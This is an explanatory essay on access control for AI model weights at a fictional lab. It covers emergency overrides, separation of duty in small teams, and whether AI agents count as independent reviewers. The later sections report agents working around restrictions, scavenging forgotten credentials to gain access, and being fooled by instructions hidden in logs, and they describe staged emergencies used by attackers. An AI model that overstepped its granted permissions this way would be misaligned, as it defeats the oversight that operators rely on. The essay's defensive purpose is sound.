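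A level can also require the user to confirm the override. Brucker and Petritsch want the system to explain, when it asks for confirmation, what the user isn't permitted to do, why, and what the risks are. In a major disaster, the company can activate a level that doesn't require confirmation. Afterwards, a reviewer examines the log, which can include the level and the user's justification.

### What happened in hospitals

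Hospitals have a strong reason to make overrides easy. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is hard to predict and that in a crisis, access to information takes precedence over privacy. But Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analyzed the access logs of a hospital's patient record system and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely to be considered exceptional. The log was too large, and many of the recorded reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

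Rostad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway, which had two kinds of override. One was for legitimate everyday needs that the access rules did not cover, and the other was for emergencies. According to Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, staff used the everyday override 54,096 times in one month, or in 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times, or about once in 4,700 views.

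At only two minutes each, reviewing a month's everyday exceptions would take about 1,800 hours, or twelve people working full time. Reviewing the 67 emergencies would take one person less than a week, even at half an hour each. In a simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, auditing every override at a large hospital was similarly unfeasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large job.

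Routine overrides also make the stated reasons less useful. Hystad cites a study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo in which a third of the heaviest users of exceptions didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Software can help sort the log. In a pilot that ended in 2012, Oslo University Hospital scored about 7.3 million record views against patterns of suspicious behavior. The program gave 150 of them especially high scores, and managers followed up on 29 of those. That is a manageable number, but the pilot tested only eight patterns, so it could easily have missed other kinds of misuse.

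Ferreira studied a narrower override at a large hospital in Porto. A Portuguese law required special protection for genetic information, and the hospital authorized 11 doctors to read reports containing it. Other doctors saw a warning and had to give a reason to continue. Over eight months, they went ahead 562 times and gave up 448 times, so the warning stopped 44% of attempts. Before the change, all such attempts had succeeded.

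Ferreira counts this as a gain for confidentiality, and it probably is. But the log doesn't show how many of the 448 came from idle curiosity and how many came from doctors who needed the report and gave up. Review can deter legitimate access too. Hystad cites a Norwegian survey of 395 health workers in which 5.1% had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show that they had read it. Fernhill should promise not to punish an honest override that turns out to be unnecessary.

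In 146 of the 562 overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they should belong to the authorized group. If they were right, the hospital needed to correct its list of authorized doctors. Rostad and Edsberg also saw informative reasons as a starting point for better rules. If Dana restarts project 4's run three times in a month, Fernhill needs another engineer on the project.

### Restarting the failed run

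Suppose idle machines cost Fernhill $20,000 an hour. Waiting from 2 a.m. to 9 a.m. would cost $140,000, which justifies letting someone restart the run but not exposing the weights. Hospitals allow access when in doubt because a patient may die without it. Fernhill can do the same for operations it can undo, and refuse any that might let the weights leave the company.

It could define two emergency levels for this case. Under the first, a Training Engineer from any other project may work on project 4. If none answers within 15 minutes, Ines activates the second, which lets Dana restart the run. This gives Dana one permission rather than the Training Engineer role. She can run code that the team has already reviewed and signed, starting from the latest checkpoint that loads, but she can't change the code, open the weights or delete the failed checkpoint.

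The system also phones a second person, who doesn't have to approve the restart but can stop it. Dana's permission expires after an hour. The job continues under its own narrow credentials until a Training Engineer takes it over in the morning, and the history lists Dana as a co-author of its checkpoints.

If the restart fails, someone may need to inspect the raw file. An override can then lift the working-hours restriction on the Weights Reader role, but a Release Approver must still approve the request. If no approver answers, the run waits. Fernhill has three approvers, so putting one on call each week would avoid most of these delays.

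### Stopping a suspected theft

Now suppose Ines sees Priya's account sending large amounts of data to an unknown address. If Ines had to wait 15 minutes for a colleague's approval, a thief who had got around the output limits could copy a whole checkpoint in that time. Even DWP's standard, which requires monitoring of the most sensitive administrative privileges within 15 minutes, could be too slow.

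Ines should therefore be able to cut off the account alone and explain afterwards. Brucker and Petritsch allow for this with emergency levels that tighten the regular policy instead of loosening it:

access is allowed ⇔ the regular policy allows it ∧ no active tightening level denies it

Ines activates a level that denies Priya's account all access. Fernhill has to make sure this also ends her open sessions and cancels her jobs' credentials without waiting for their daily renewal.

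Stopping access needs much weaker safeguards than gaining it because Fernhill can restore access after a mistaken suspension but can't retrieve stolen weights. If Ines suspends Priya by mistake, Priya loses some work and gets her access back. A login, a log entry and an alert to the Auditors are enough for a suspension, and more people should be able to stop access than grant it. Infrastructure Operators, for example, should be able to disconnect a checkpoint store from the network.

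A saboteur could still use suspensions to halt training, and a thief could use them to lock out the people investigating. No one acting alone should be able to suspend the whole security team or the Auditors. An emergency stop shouldn't delete anything, because destroying an encryption key could make a checkpoint permanently unreadable. Restoring Priya's account gives her access again, so it takes two people.

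### What an override may suspend

Fernhill's rules for overrides that loosen access follow from what it can repair later:

| Rule | May an override suspend it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role membership | Yes, for one listed permission | The person who can help may have the wrong role |
| DSD | Yes | It mainly prevents accidents |
| Working hours and waiting times | Yes | Failures happen at night too |
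| Second person's approval to read or copy weights | No | Nobody can undo a copy |
| Evaluation and approval before release | No | A launch can wait |
| Logging | No | The reviewer would have no evidence |
| Alert to a second person | No | That person can stop a false emergency in progress |
| Ban on reviewing one's own override | No | People could excuse their own misuse |

An override gives Dana a permission without the role, so SSD won't detect a forbidden combination of emergency and ordinary permissions. Before adopting an emergency rule, Fernhill should repeat its direct check of who can complete a release or a raw read, counting every emergency permission as if the person already had it.

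An Auditor reviews each override on the next working day. The Auditor should compare Dana's reason with what she did and find out what caused the failure.

### Sealed emergency accounts

The older way to provide emergency access is to set up, in advance, a powerful account that nobody normally uses. The company keeps the password on paper in a sealed envelope or glass cabinet, or puts the credentials on a smart card. Brucker and Petritsch object that such accounts take work to manage and that the credentials may be lost or stolen. They think emergency levels make these accounts unnecessary.

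That is true only while the access system works. If Fernhill's central directory fails, or an attacker locks out its administrators, no system can evaluate an emergency level. DWP reserves break-glass access for this kind of lockout, as a last resort. Fernhill needs one such account to repair the directory. It can split the passphrase between two envelopes, in safes that different people control, so nobody can use the account alone. The account shouldn't have access to the keys that decrypt checkpoints. If the log server is also down, a third person should write down every command.

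An untested account may not work when Fernhill needs it. One of the envelope holders may have left the company, or the account may depend on the login server that has just failed. Fernhill's four-week limit on unused access would also disable the account unless the company makes an exception. Every quarter, the two holders should log in with the normal login server disconnected, make a harmless change and confirm that the Auditors received an alert. They should then set a new passphrase and seal it.

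### Staged emergencies

An attacker can create the emergency that justifies an override. An Infrastructure Operator could crash project 4's run and then ask to restart it, but this would only let them run signed code. An outsider could phone Dana at 2 a.m. using a synthetic copy of an executive's voice and demand raw weights to save the run. DWP requires staff to verify remote requests for administrative actions through a second, cryptographically secured channel, because a familiar voice or face on a call may be a deepfake. Even if the caller fooled Dana, she has no emergency permission to read weights.

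A more careful attacker might combine the two emergencies. A false alarm about Priya would lead Ines to suspend her account, and if the run then failed, someone else could ask for emergency access to her project. Levels that tighten access should therefore take precedence over levels that loosen it. While Fernhill is investigating a possible theft from project 4, nobody should be able to activate a level that loosens access to it, even if the run stays down until morning.

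## What can a team do when it is too small to split roles?

When Priya was on a plane, nobody else on project 4 could restart its training run. A team of five has this kind of problem whenever someone is ill. Separation of duty makes the problem worse, because each rule that bars someone from a step leaves fewer people to do it.

### How many people the rules need

If an SSD constraint bars anyone from holding *n* or more of *m* roles, each person can hold at most *n* − 1, so filling all the roles takes at least *m* / (*n* − 1) people, rounded up. Fernhill needs at least four people to fill its four release roles when *n* is 2, and at least two when *n* is 3.

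Those numbers assume nobody is away. When *n* is 2, one absence leaves a role empty, so every role needs a second holder and the team needs 4 × 2 = 8 people.

Fernhill's full role table requires more people. Its first SSD constraint prevents anyone from holding more than one of five roles. An Infrastructure Operator can also be the Evaluator, but a second Training Engineer has to review new code, so six people can just about run the company. To cope with any one absence, it needs eleven people: three Training Engineers and two people in each of the other four roles.

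### Planning for absences

Most research on access control concerns keeping people out. Li, Tripunitara and Wang (2006), in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, proposed a kind of policy that requires a company to let enough people in. They write it as

rp⟨P, s, d, t⟩

where *P* is the set of permissions a task requires. Whichever *s* people are missing, the company must still be able to form *d* separate teams of at most *t* people each, and the members of each team must have every permission in *P* between them. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, the longer journal version, explain that the idea came to them after Hurricane Katrina. An organization may have to send out several teams in a disaster that also keeps its own staff from getting to work.

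Fernhill mostly needs the simple form, with one team of any size:

rp⟨{write, evaluate, approve, deploy}, 1, 1, ∞⟩

This is easy to check because each permission needs at least *s* + 1 holders, so here the Security Administrator only has to confirm that every step has two. Policies that require several teams or limit team size are NP-hard to check in general, but a program by Li and colleagues took about 1.7 seconds for a case with 100 people, ten permissions, three absences and six teams.

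Resiliency and separation of duty place opposing demands on how a company assigns permissions. Giving everyone all permissions would satisfy every resiliency policy, while giving nobody any would satisfy every separation-of-duty policy. Some pairs of policies contradict each other. If a resiliency policy limits teams to one person (*t* = 1), somebody must be able to do the whole task alone, which separation of duty forbids. But if teams can be any size, a company can always satisfy both kinds of policy by hiring *s* + 1 people for each permission, where *s* is the number of absences it must tolerate, and giving them no other permissions. Most companies can't hire without limit, so for them the conflict comes from having too few people.

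The table shows the fewest people who can release a model at Fernhill under three different rules, if each person's permissions stay fixed:

| Rule for the four-step release | Nobody absent | Any one person absent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can finish it alone | 2 | 3 |
| It takes at least three people | 3 | 5 |
| It takes four people | 4 | 8 |

The middle row is Fernhill's original release policy. A formula from Li and colleagues shows that five people are enough for it. Four are too few. If a release must take three people, every pair in a team of four must lack some permission, which only the other two can hold. Both of them must hold it, because each permission needs two holders in case one is away. Each of the six possible pairs therefore lacks a different permission, so the team would need six permissions, but a release has only four.

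A team can manage with fewer people if it can reassign permissions temporarily. When no one may hold both of two permissions, a team normally needs four people to keep working while one is away. In an example by Li and colleagues, three are enough. Alice has one permission, Bob has the other, and Carl has neither until one of them is away, when he gets the absent person's permission. However, if Alice were away on Monday and Bob on Tuesday, Carl could perform both steps on the same checkpoint, so the system would also have to check who performed the earlier step.

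A purely history-based rule needs even fewer people. If everyone may perform any step, but only one step per release, a team can cover four steps and one absence with 4 + 1 = 5 people instead of eight. The drawback is that all five need the skills and permissions for every step, and only the history of who did what prevents one person from performing two steps in the same release.

### Secret projects at large companies

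Even a company like Fernhill, with 300 employees and three Release Approvers, can have teams too small to split roles, because large developers create small teams on purpose. Meta's and Microsoft's 2025 safety policies both describe restricting some models mainly to core groups, and a company may also keep a team small to hide a promising method from competitors.

Suppose Fernhill tells only six people about a confidential project, and Omar is the only approver among them. If he goes on holiday, nobody can approve anything. The rest of the time, he approves every request from the same five colleagues, and after sharing an office with them for six months he may not be very independent. Fernhill could strengthen separation of duty by bringing in the other two approvers, but that would weaken least privilege, because eight people would know the secret instead of six.

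Fernhill can avoid some of this by letting approvers work without knowing what the project is. To approve a raw read, an outside approver needs the requester's name, the checkpoint number, the ticket and the time limit. These are enough to catch a request that doesn't match its ticket, but not to judge whether the technical explanation makes sense. To approve a release, the approver has to read the test results and know about the model. But a release ends most of the secrecy anyway, so Fernhill can bring in more approvers a few weeks beforehand.

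### What auditors accept instead

Accountants have dealt with small teams for much longer than AI companies have. COSO, a US committee that publishes a framework for companies' internal controls, treats separation of duties as a way to reduce a risk and not as an end in itself. For smaller companies it lists four substitutes:

- Managers regularly read reports of detailed transactions.
- They pick some transactions and check the supporting documents.
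- They count physical assets and compare them with the records.
- They review reconciliations, in which someone compares two sets of accounts.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, takes a similar approach. According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, small organizations that can't separate duties can use activity monitoring, audit trails and management supervision.

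Nearly all of these substitutes check what someone has already done. This works tolerably well for office furniture components, as an example in *Staff Views* (2009) shows. The document comes from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. In the example, one employee looks after a locked storeroom of components and also keeps the inventory records, so they could take a part and change the records to hide it. The purchasing manager therefore makes spot checks and compares the results with the general ledger, which the employee can't alter.

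Fernhill could check its checkpoints the same way, by comparing their hashes with a list that the people running the storage can't edit. This would reveal missing or altered files, but not whether anyone had copied them.

The table sorts the main substitutes by whether they stop an act or reveal it later:

| Control | Prevents or detects | Effect on copying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent log review | Detects | Finds the copy after it has gone |
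| Approval from outside the team | Prevents | Works if the approver checks each request |
| Rotating duties | Mostly detects | May separate two people who collude |
| Compulsory leave | Detects | Can expose a slow leak but not a quick copy |
| Limits on the operation | Prevents | Works even against someone acting alone |
| Hosted service that holds one key | Prevents | Stops the team from decrypting a file without the host |

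A small team that protects its weights only by reading logs can't stop a theft. A thief can copy a checkpoint in minutes, and a reviewer who reads the logs monthly may find out four weeks later. Detection is still useful because some people won't steal if they expect to be caught, and a reviewer who finds sabotage can tell the team to go back to a clean checkpoint.

Compulsory leave helps expose frauds that take continuing work to hide. A clerk who hides a theft with false entries has to keep making them, and a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice that the accounts no longer add up. Leave doesn't help in this way against someone who has already copied a model's weights, because that person has no continuing work to do. But if an engineer is leaking the weights slowly through job outputs to stay under a limit, a colleague running the same jobs might notice the extra data.

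Rotating people between roles also needs care. An engineer who trains models in the spring and approves them in the autumn may end up approving models derived from their own checkpoints. A small team should rotate approval among its approvers and keep its engineers in their existing roles.

Limits on the operation suit small teams best because enforcing them doesn't take a second person every day. If the internal service limits its total output, it matters less that nobody is watching. But somebody has to set the limit, and in a team of five that person probably also trains models.

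A hosted service can take over that job. PCAOB accepts the use of outside parties to divide incompatible duties and notes that packaged software can also help. COSO adds that staff at small companies generally lack the expertise to tamper with such software. An AI team has that expertise, so Fernhill should choose a service whose code and settings its own staff can't access.

The host can also hold half of each decryption key. Let *K* be the key to a checkpoint. The team keeps a random string *K*₁ of the same length, and the host keeps

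K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the halves gives back the key, since K₁ ⊕ K₂ = K, but neither half alone reveals anything about it. The host sends its half only to an isolated machine, and only after someone has approved the request. If the host also runs that machine, its own staff may be able to get at both halves, so the arrangement protects the weights better from Fernhill's employees than from the host's.

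### Evidence from occupational fraud

All these arrangements make it harder to act alone. The NIST control reproduced by Open Security Architecture describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Nobody has published statistics on how often insiders collude to steal model weights, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary workplace fraud.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is the latest of the regular reports by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, and nearly half of them involved more than one person:

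| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but larger schemes may also need more people. Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, and vendors another 29%.

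The size of the organization made much less difference:

| Employees | Median loss |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | $126,000 |
| 100–999 | $110,000 |
| 1,000–9,999 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 or more | $123,000 |

A loss of $126,000 does far more harm to a company of 50 people than to a bank. Small organizations were also less likely to use the measures auditors recommend as substitutes for splitting roles. Only 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees used job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 32% of larger ones, and 16% held surprise audits, compared with 52%.

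Losses were lower in organizations that had these controls. The median loss was $65,000 with rotation or compulsory leave and $128,000 without. With surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000 rather than $149,000, and the typical fraud lasted 8 months rather than 16. These comparisons don't prove that the controls caused the difference, because a company that holds surprise audits probably takes fraud seriously in other ways too.

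The sample is strongly biased toward large, solved frauds. In an online survey, ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody noticed and frauds that separation of duty prevented. The report therefore can't show how often a two-person rule works, although it shows that finding an accomplice is not rare.

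The survey's dollar figures are a poor guide to the harm from stolen model weights. A typical fraud in the survey ran for 12 months before detection, and a clerk who takes $5,000 a month does half as much damage if caught in half the time. A theft of weights, however, can be complete on the first day. In the survey, 15% of victims recovered all their money and 29% recovered part of it. A developer can sue someone who steals weights but can't be sure that no copies remain. Sabotage is closer to ordinary fraud, since an engineer who corrupts training data a little every week does less harm if a reviewer checks the data in the second month.

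### A plan for five people

Imagine Fernhill in its first year, when its only employees are Dana, Priya, Lena, Omar and the founder, Ruth. They have no security team, and they rent storage and computing from a hosting company. Five people can't fill the role table that Fernhill adopted later, so they have to choose which duties to separate first. They should start with those that involve actions they couldn't undo.

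1. **Reading raw weights.** Dana, Priya or Lena may ask, and Omar or Ruth must approve before the host releases its half of the key. This comes first because one person could otherwise do it in a single step, and nobody can take a copy back.
2. **Changing the settings.** Anyone who can appoint an approver or switch off the first rule can get around it. The host therefore changes roles or limits only when two employees ask and a named outsider, such as a non-executive director, confirms.
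3. **Approving a release.** Neither approver trains, tests or deploys models. The team can withdraw a bad release from its servers, so this is less urgent than protecting the files.
4. **Evaluating a model.** Whoever wrote a checkpoint may not record its official test results.

The team can leave training and deployment together, which the later Fernhill forbids. It also doesn't need a second person for deletions if the host keeps deleted checkpoints for 90 days. The four release permissions then go to these people:

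| | Write | Evaluate | Deploy | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Priya | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Lena | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Omar | – | – | – | Yes |
| Ruth | – | – | – | Yes |

A release takes at least three people because no two people together have all four permissions. Two people have permission to do each step, so a release can go ahead when any one of the five is away. If Lena is ill, Dana trains the model, Priya evaluates it, Omar approves it and Dana deploys it.

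SSD can enforce most of this. Three constraints keep Release Approver apart from each of the other roles, and ({Training Engineer, Evaluator, Infrastructure Operator}, 3) stops anyone from holding all three of those. SSD can't stop Priya from evaluating her own checkpoint, so the release software has to check who trained and evaluated it. If Priya trains a model and Lena then falls ill, nobody is allowed to evaluate it until Lena comes back. Dana should therefore do most of the training, so that Priya is free to evaluate.

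Because each step has two holders, the team can also require each of its five members to take two weeks' leave a year, without access, while someone else does their work. If Omar is on leave and Ruth is ill, raw reads and releases have to wait until one of them returns.

Ruth is the hardest person to restrain. COSO warns that a founder who knows every part of a small business can usually override its controls. Ruth can't request the weights herself, but she could tell Priya to request them and then approve the request. So any request Ruth approves should also need the outsider's confirmation if the weights would leave the isolated machine. She also has the most reason to want an early launch, so Omar should approve releases when he is available.

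COSO recommends a capable board and a way for staff to report misconduct without reprisals, but admits that small companies often struggle to find independent directors. Fernhill could instead pay a security firm to confirm changes. A second firm should read the host's logs every month, starting with raw reads, changed settings and any release that Ruth approved.

The sixth employee should take over account administration, with the outsider still confirming changes. With eight people sharing the release work, Fernhill could give each a single release role and still cover an absence. With eleven people, it could adopt its full role table and still cover an absence.

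## Can an AI agent count as a separate person?

In Fernhill's first year, each of its five people could run a dozen AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own next step and carries it out with tools. If an agent counted as a person, the company would no longer be short of approvers. The ANSI standard limits users to human beings, excluding autonomous agents for simplicity, but its AddUser command would still accept an agent because it checks only that the name is new.

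This simplification mattered little in 2004, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes internal models with access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations and weights, and with a growing role in code review and security monitoring. The EU's code of practice treats such models as possible insiders and requires its signatories to guard against theft or sabotage "carried out by models".

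### Three places for an agent in the model

Suppose a training run on project 4 goes wrong soon after saving checkpoint 70. Priya, who is a Training Engineer on project 4 and an Evaluator on project 7, tells an agent to find the cause. The agent needs to read the run's logs and loss curves and start short test jobs from checkpoint 70.

The quickest arrangement is to let the agent work inside Priya's session, which gives it every permission of her active roles. It could start a full training run or request the deletion of old checkpoints, although debugging requires neither. It could also drop Training Engineer, activate Evaluator and record test results for project 7. DSD allows this because the two roles are never active together. The log would show only Priya's name. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate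 that person, which makes it hard to prove who did what.

Fernhill could instead add the agent as a user called debug-1 with its own roles, as it does with service accounts. The log would record its actions separately from Priya's, and SSD would stop it from becoming both a Training Engineer and a Release Approver. But debug-1 would keep its roles between tasks, when nobody needs them. If several teams shared it, it would need a role on each of their projects, and Priya could use it to read loss curves from project 11, which she can't open herself. The system would also treat Priya and debug-1 as two users even when she makes the decisions for both.

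In the third arrangement, debug-1 has its own name but borrows permissions from Priya for one task. As with training jobs, the system grants only what both her role and the task's list allow. Her role is Training Engineer on project 4, and the list allows reading the run's logs, reading its loss curves, and starting test jobs that save their output in the experiments store. The grant expires after four hours.

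*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) recommends limits of this kind on delegated authority, and checking the authority again when the agent acts, because circumstances may have changed. If the Security Administrator removes Priya from project 4 at noon, the agent's request at 12:05 should fail. If debug-1 passes part of the work to another agent, that agent should get no more than debug-1's three permissions.

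| | In Priya's session | Own roles | Task grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Anything in her active roles, and it can switch roles | Anything in its own roles, at any time | Three operations for four hours |
| Name in the log | Priya | debug-1 | debug-1, acting for Priya |
| Parties the system counts | One | Two | One, if it counts by the person |

Fernhill should use task grants, though listing the permissions is difficult. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The fault might be in a data file that isn't on Priya's list, and the agent would then have to ask her for access. An engineer running three agents that each asked four times a day would answer 12 requests a day. In its post, NIST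 compares this to attackers sending someone login prompts until the person approves one out of habit. Priya could avoid most of the requests by first approving a plan that covers every data file the run used.

An agent may also exceed the permissions it was granted. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping, both in evaluations and in internal use. NIST's post warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to get more access. Fernhill should therefore run debug-1 in a sandbox that contains no other credentials, and should not give it access to any shared code repository like OpenAI's, where one permission covers many projects.

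NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers what to do when such limits fail and an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. One of its ten voluntary practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

### NIST's work on agent identity

A task grant works only if each system can identify which agent is making a request and for whom. In 2025, as part of a project to adapt its security controls to AI, NIST proposed separate use cases for single agents and groups of agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, it proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could identify agents, authorize them, link them to particular users and log what they do.

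Booth and colleagues list several existing standards that the project might use:

- OAuth issues tokens that let a program use a service on someone's behalf.
- SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities.
- SCIM creates, updates and removes identities across several systems.
- Next Generation Access Control bases decisions on attributes of users and objects, and supports delegation.

INCITS 359 is not on the list, so Fernhill can't expect the project to explain how agents fit into the NIST role model, though it can still use roles to decide what a token may permit. The project would start with agents inside a company and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

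NIST's August post, which drew on public comments about the concept paper, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates it. It advises against lending agents passwords or long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains such a key can use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The blog series continued in October with Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Galluzzo's (2026) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November conference talk, reports that the concept paper received over 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned.

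With these standards, Fernhill's log can show that debug-1 acted for Priya. Booth and colleagues also ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that people can authorize its actions. They don't ask whether an agent can be the second party in a separation-of-duty rule.

### Do two agents fail independently?

Suppose debug-1 finds the fault in the code that loads training data, then writes a fix. Fernhill requires a second Training Engineer to review new code before the system signs it. If another agent could do the review, the run could restart within minutes.

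Separation of duty works only if the second party has a good chance of catching what the first got wrong. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss a certain kind of flaw with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If *p* is 10% and the two are independent, both miss 1% of such flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, both miss 10%, so the reviewer catches no flaw that the other missed.

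These numbers are only illustrative, but a high correlation between two copies of one model is likely because they learned from the same data and probably have many of the same blind spots. A misleading instruction hidden in a log file could fool both, and a backdoor in the weights would be in both. A reviewer built on another company's model should have fewer of these problems. But if Priya directs both agents, she can still tell both to ignore the same ten lines of code.

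Yu and colleagues similarly argue that, in software design, dividing responsibilities between components creates an enforceable security boundary only if the components also have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains (so one fault can't disable both).

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents check each other's work. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible because each treatment cost $4,000. They compared how a single agent and a team handled the conflict. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all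 running the same model, and each combination of model and setup ran about 30 times.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A lab therefore can't assume that a more capable model will work more safely in a team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

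Srinivasan and colleagues also made each coder's work depend on a reviewer's approval. They tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main reason teams did worse than single agents in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm, or fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviors, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

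The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Fernhill should be careful about copying this, because separation of duty would not give one agent both the power to change any file and the job of judging the result. Fernhill could instead let the lead test everything and block a change, but leave the corrections to others.

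The study is good evidence against the assumption that a second agent makes work safe. But every team used copies of one Claude model, so it can't show whether a reviewer built on a different model would do better. Its agents also cooperated, so it didn't test whether a reviewer would catch deliberate sabotage.

### Counting by the responsible person

Fernhill should count the people behind the agents. Let people(x) be the set of people who gave the instructions for step *x* or could change them alone. If a person performs the step without an agent, the set contains only that person. Two steps count as separate only if

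people(x) ∩ people(y) = ∅

If Priya directs both the agent that writes the fix and the agent that reviews it, both sets are {Priya}, so the review doesn't count. If Noor, another Training Engineer, reviews the fix instead, the sets are {Priya} and {Noor}, so the review counts.

The same principle applies to SSD. Fernhill should combine each person's roles with those of all the agents that person directs. Otherwise Priya, who is not allowed to be a Release Approver, could direct an agent that is one.

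*ContextNest* shows why this addition is needed. In its governed mode, authors can't approve their own versions, but the system typically identifies people by email address. If Priya's agent had its own email address, the agent could write a document and Priya could approve it without breaking that rule.

Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on what it can do. The owner may not be the person directing the agent on a particular day, so Fernhill should record both.

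The infrastructure team maintains the software behind every agent, but Fernhill can leave its members out of the sets as long as every change to that software needs a second person's approval. This is because the definition includes only people who could change the instructions on their own. If the team's members belonged to every set, no two steps could be separate.

A more serious objection is that Noor might let her own agent review the fix overnight and never look at it. This would count as two people under the rule, even though neither had read the code and both agents might run the same model. For irreversible or highly sensitive steps, the second person must therefore make the decision personally. At Fernhill these steps include raw reads, releases and role assignments, so no agent may be a Release Approver or a Security Administrator.

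Code review is harder, because AI writes far more code than Noor can read. Fernhill also relies on review to stop engineers from hiding weights in a job's output. Noor could check all the code that affects what a job may read, save or send out, and leave the rest to an agent that Priya doesn't control. This would be less thorough than reading every line, and a flaw in the code Noor didn't read could still damage a model.

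Agents are more useful as additional reviewers. An agent can read every line at any hour and may notice errors that Noor would miss. Suppose Noor misses 10% of flaws and the agent catches half of those, so 5% get through. If Noor starts to rely on the agent and misses 25%, 12.5% get through even if the agent still catches half, which is more than the 10% she would miss working carefully alone. The agent helps only if her miss rate stays below 20%.

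Fernhill can reduce this risk by having Noor record her decision before she sees the agent's comments. The agent may hold up a change but can't approve one, and Noor can overrule its objection by giving a written reason. If someone tricks the agent into finding nothing wrong, the change still needs Noor's approval.
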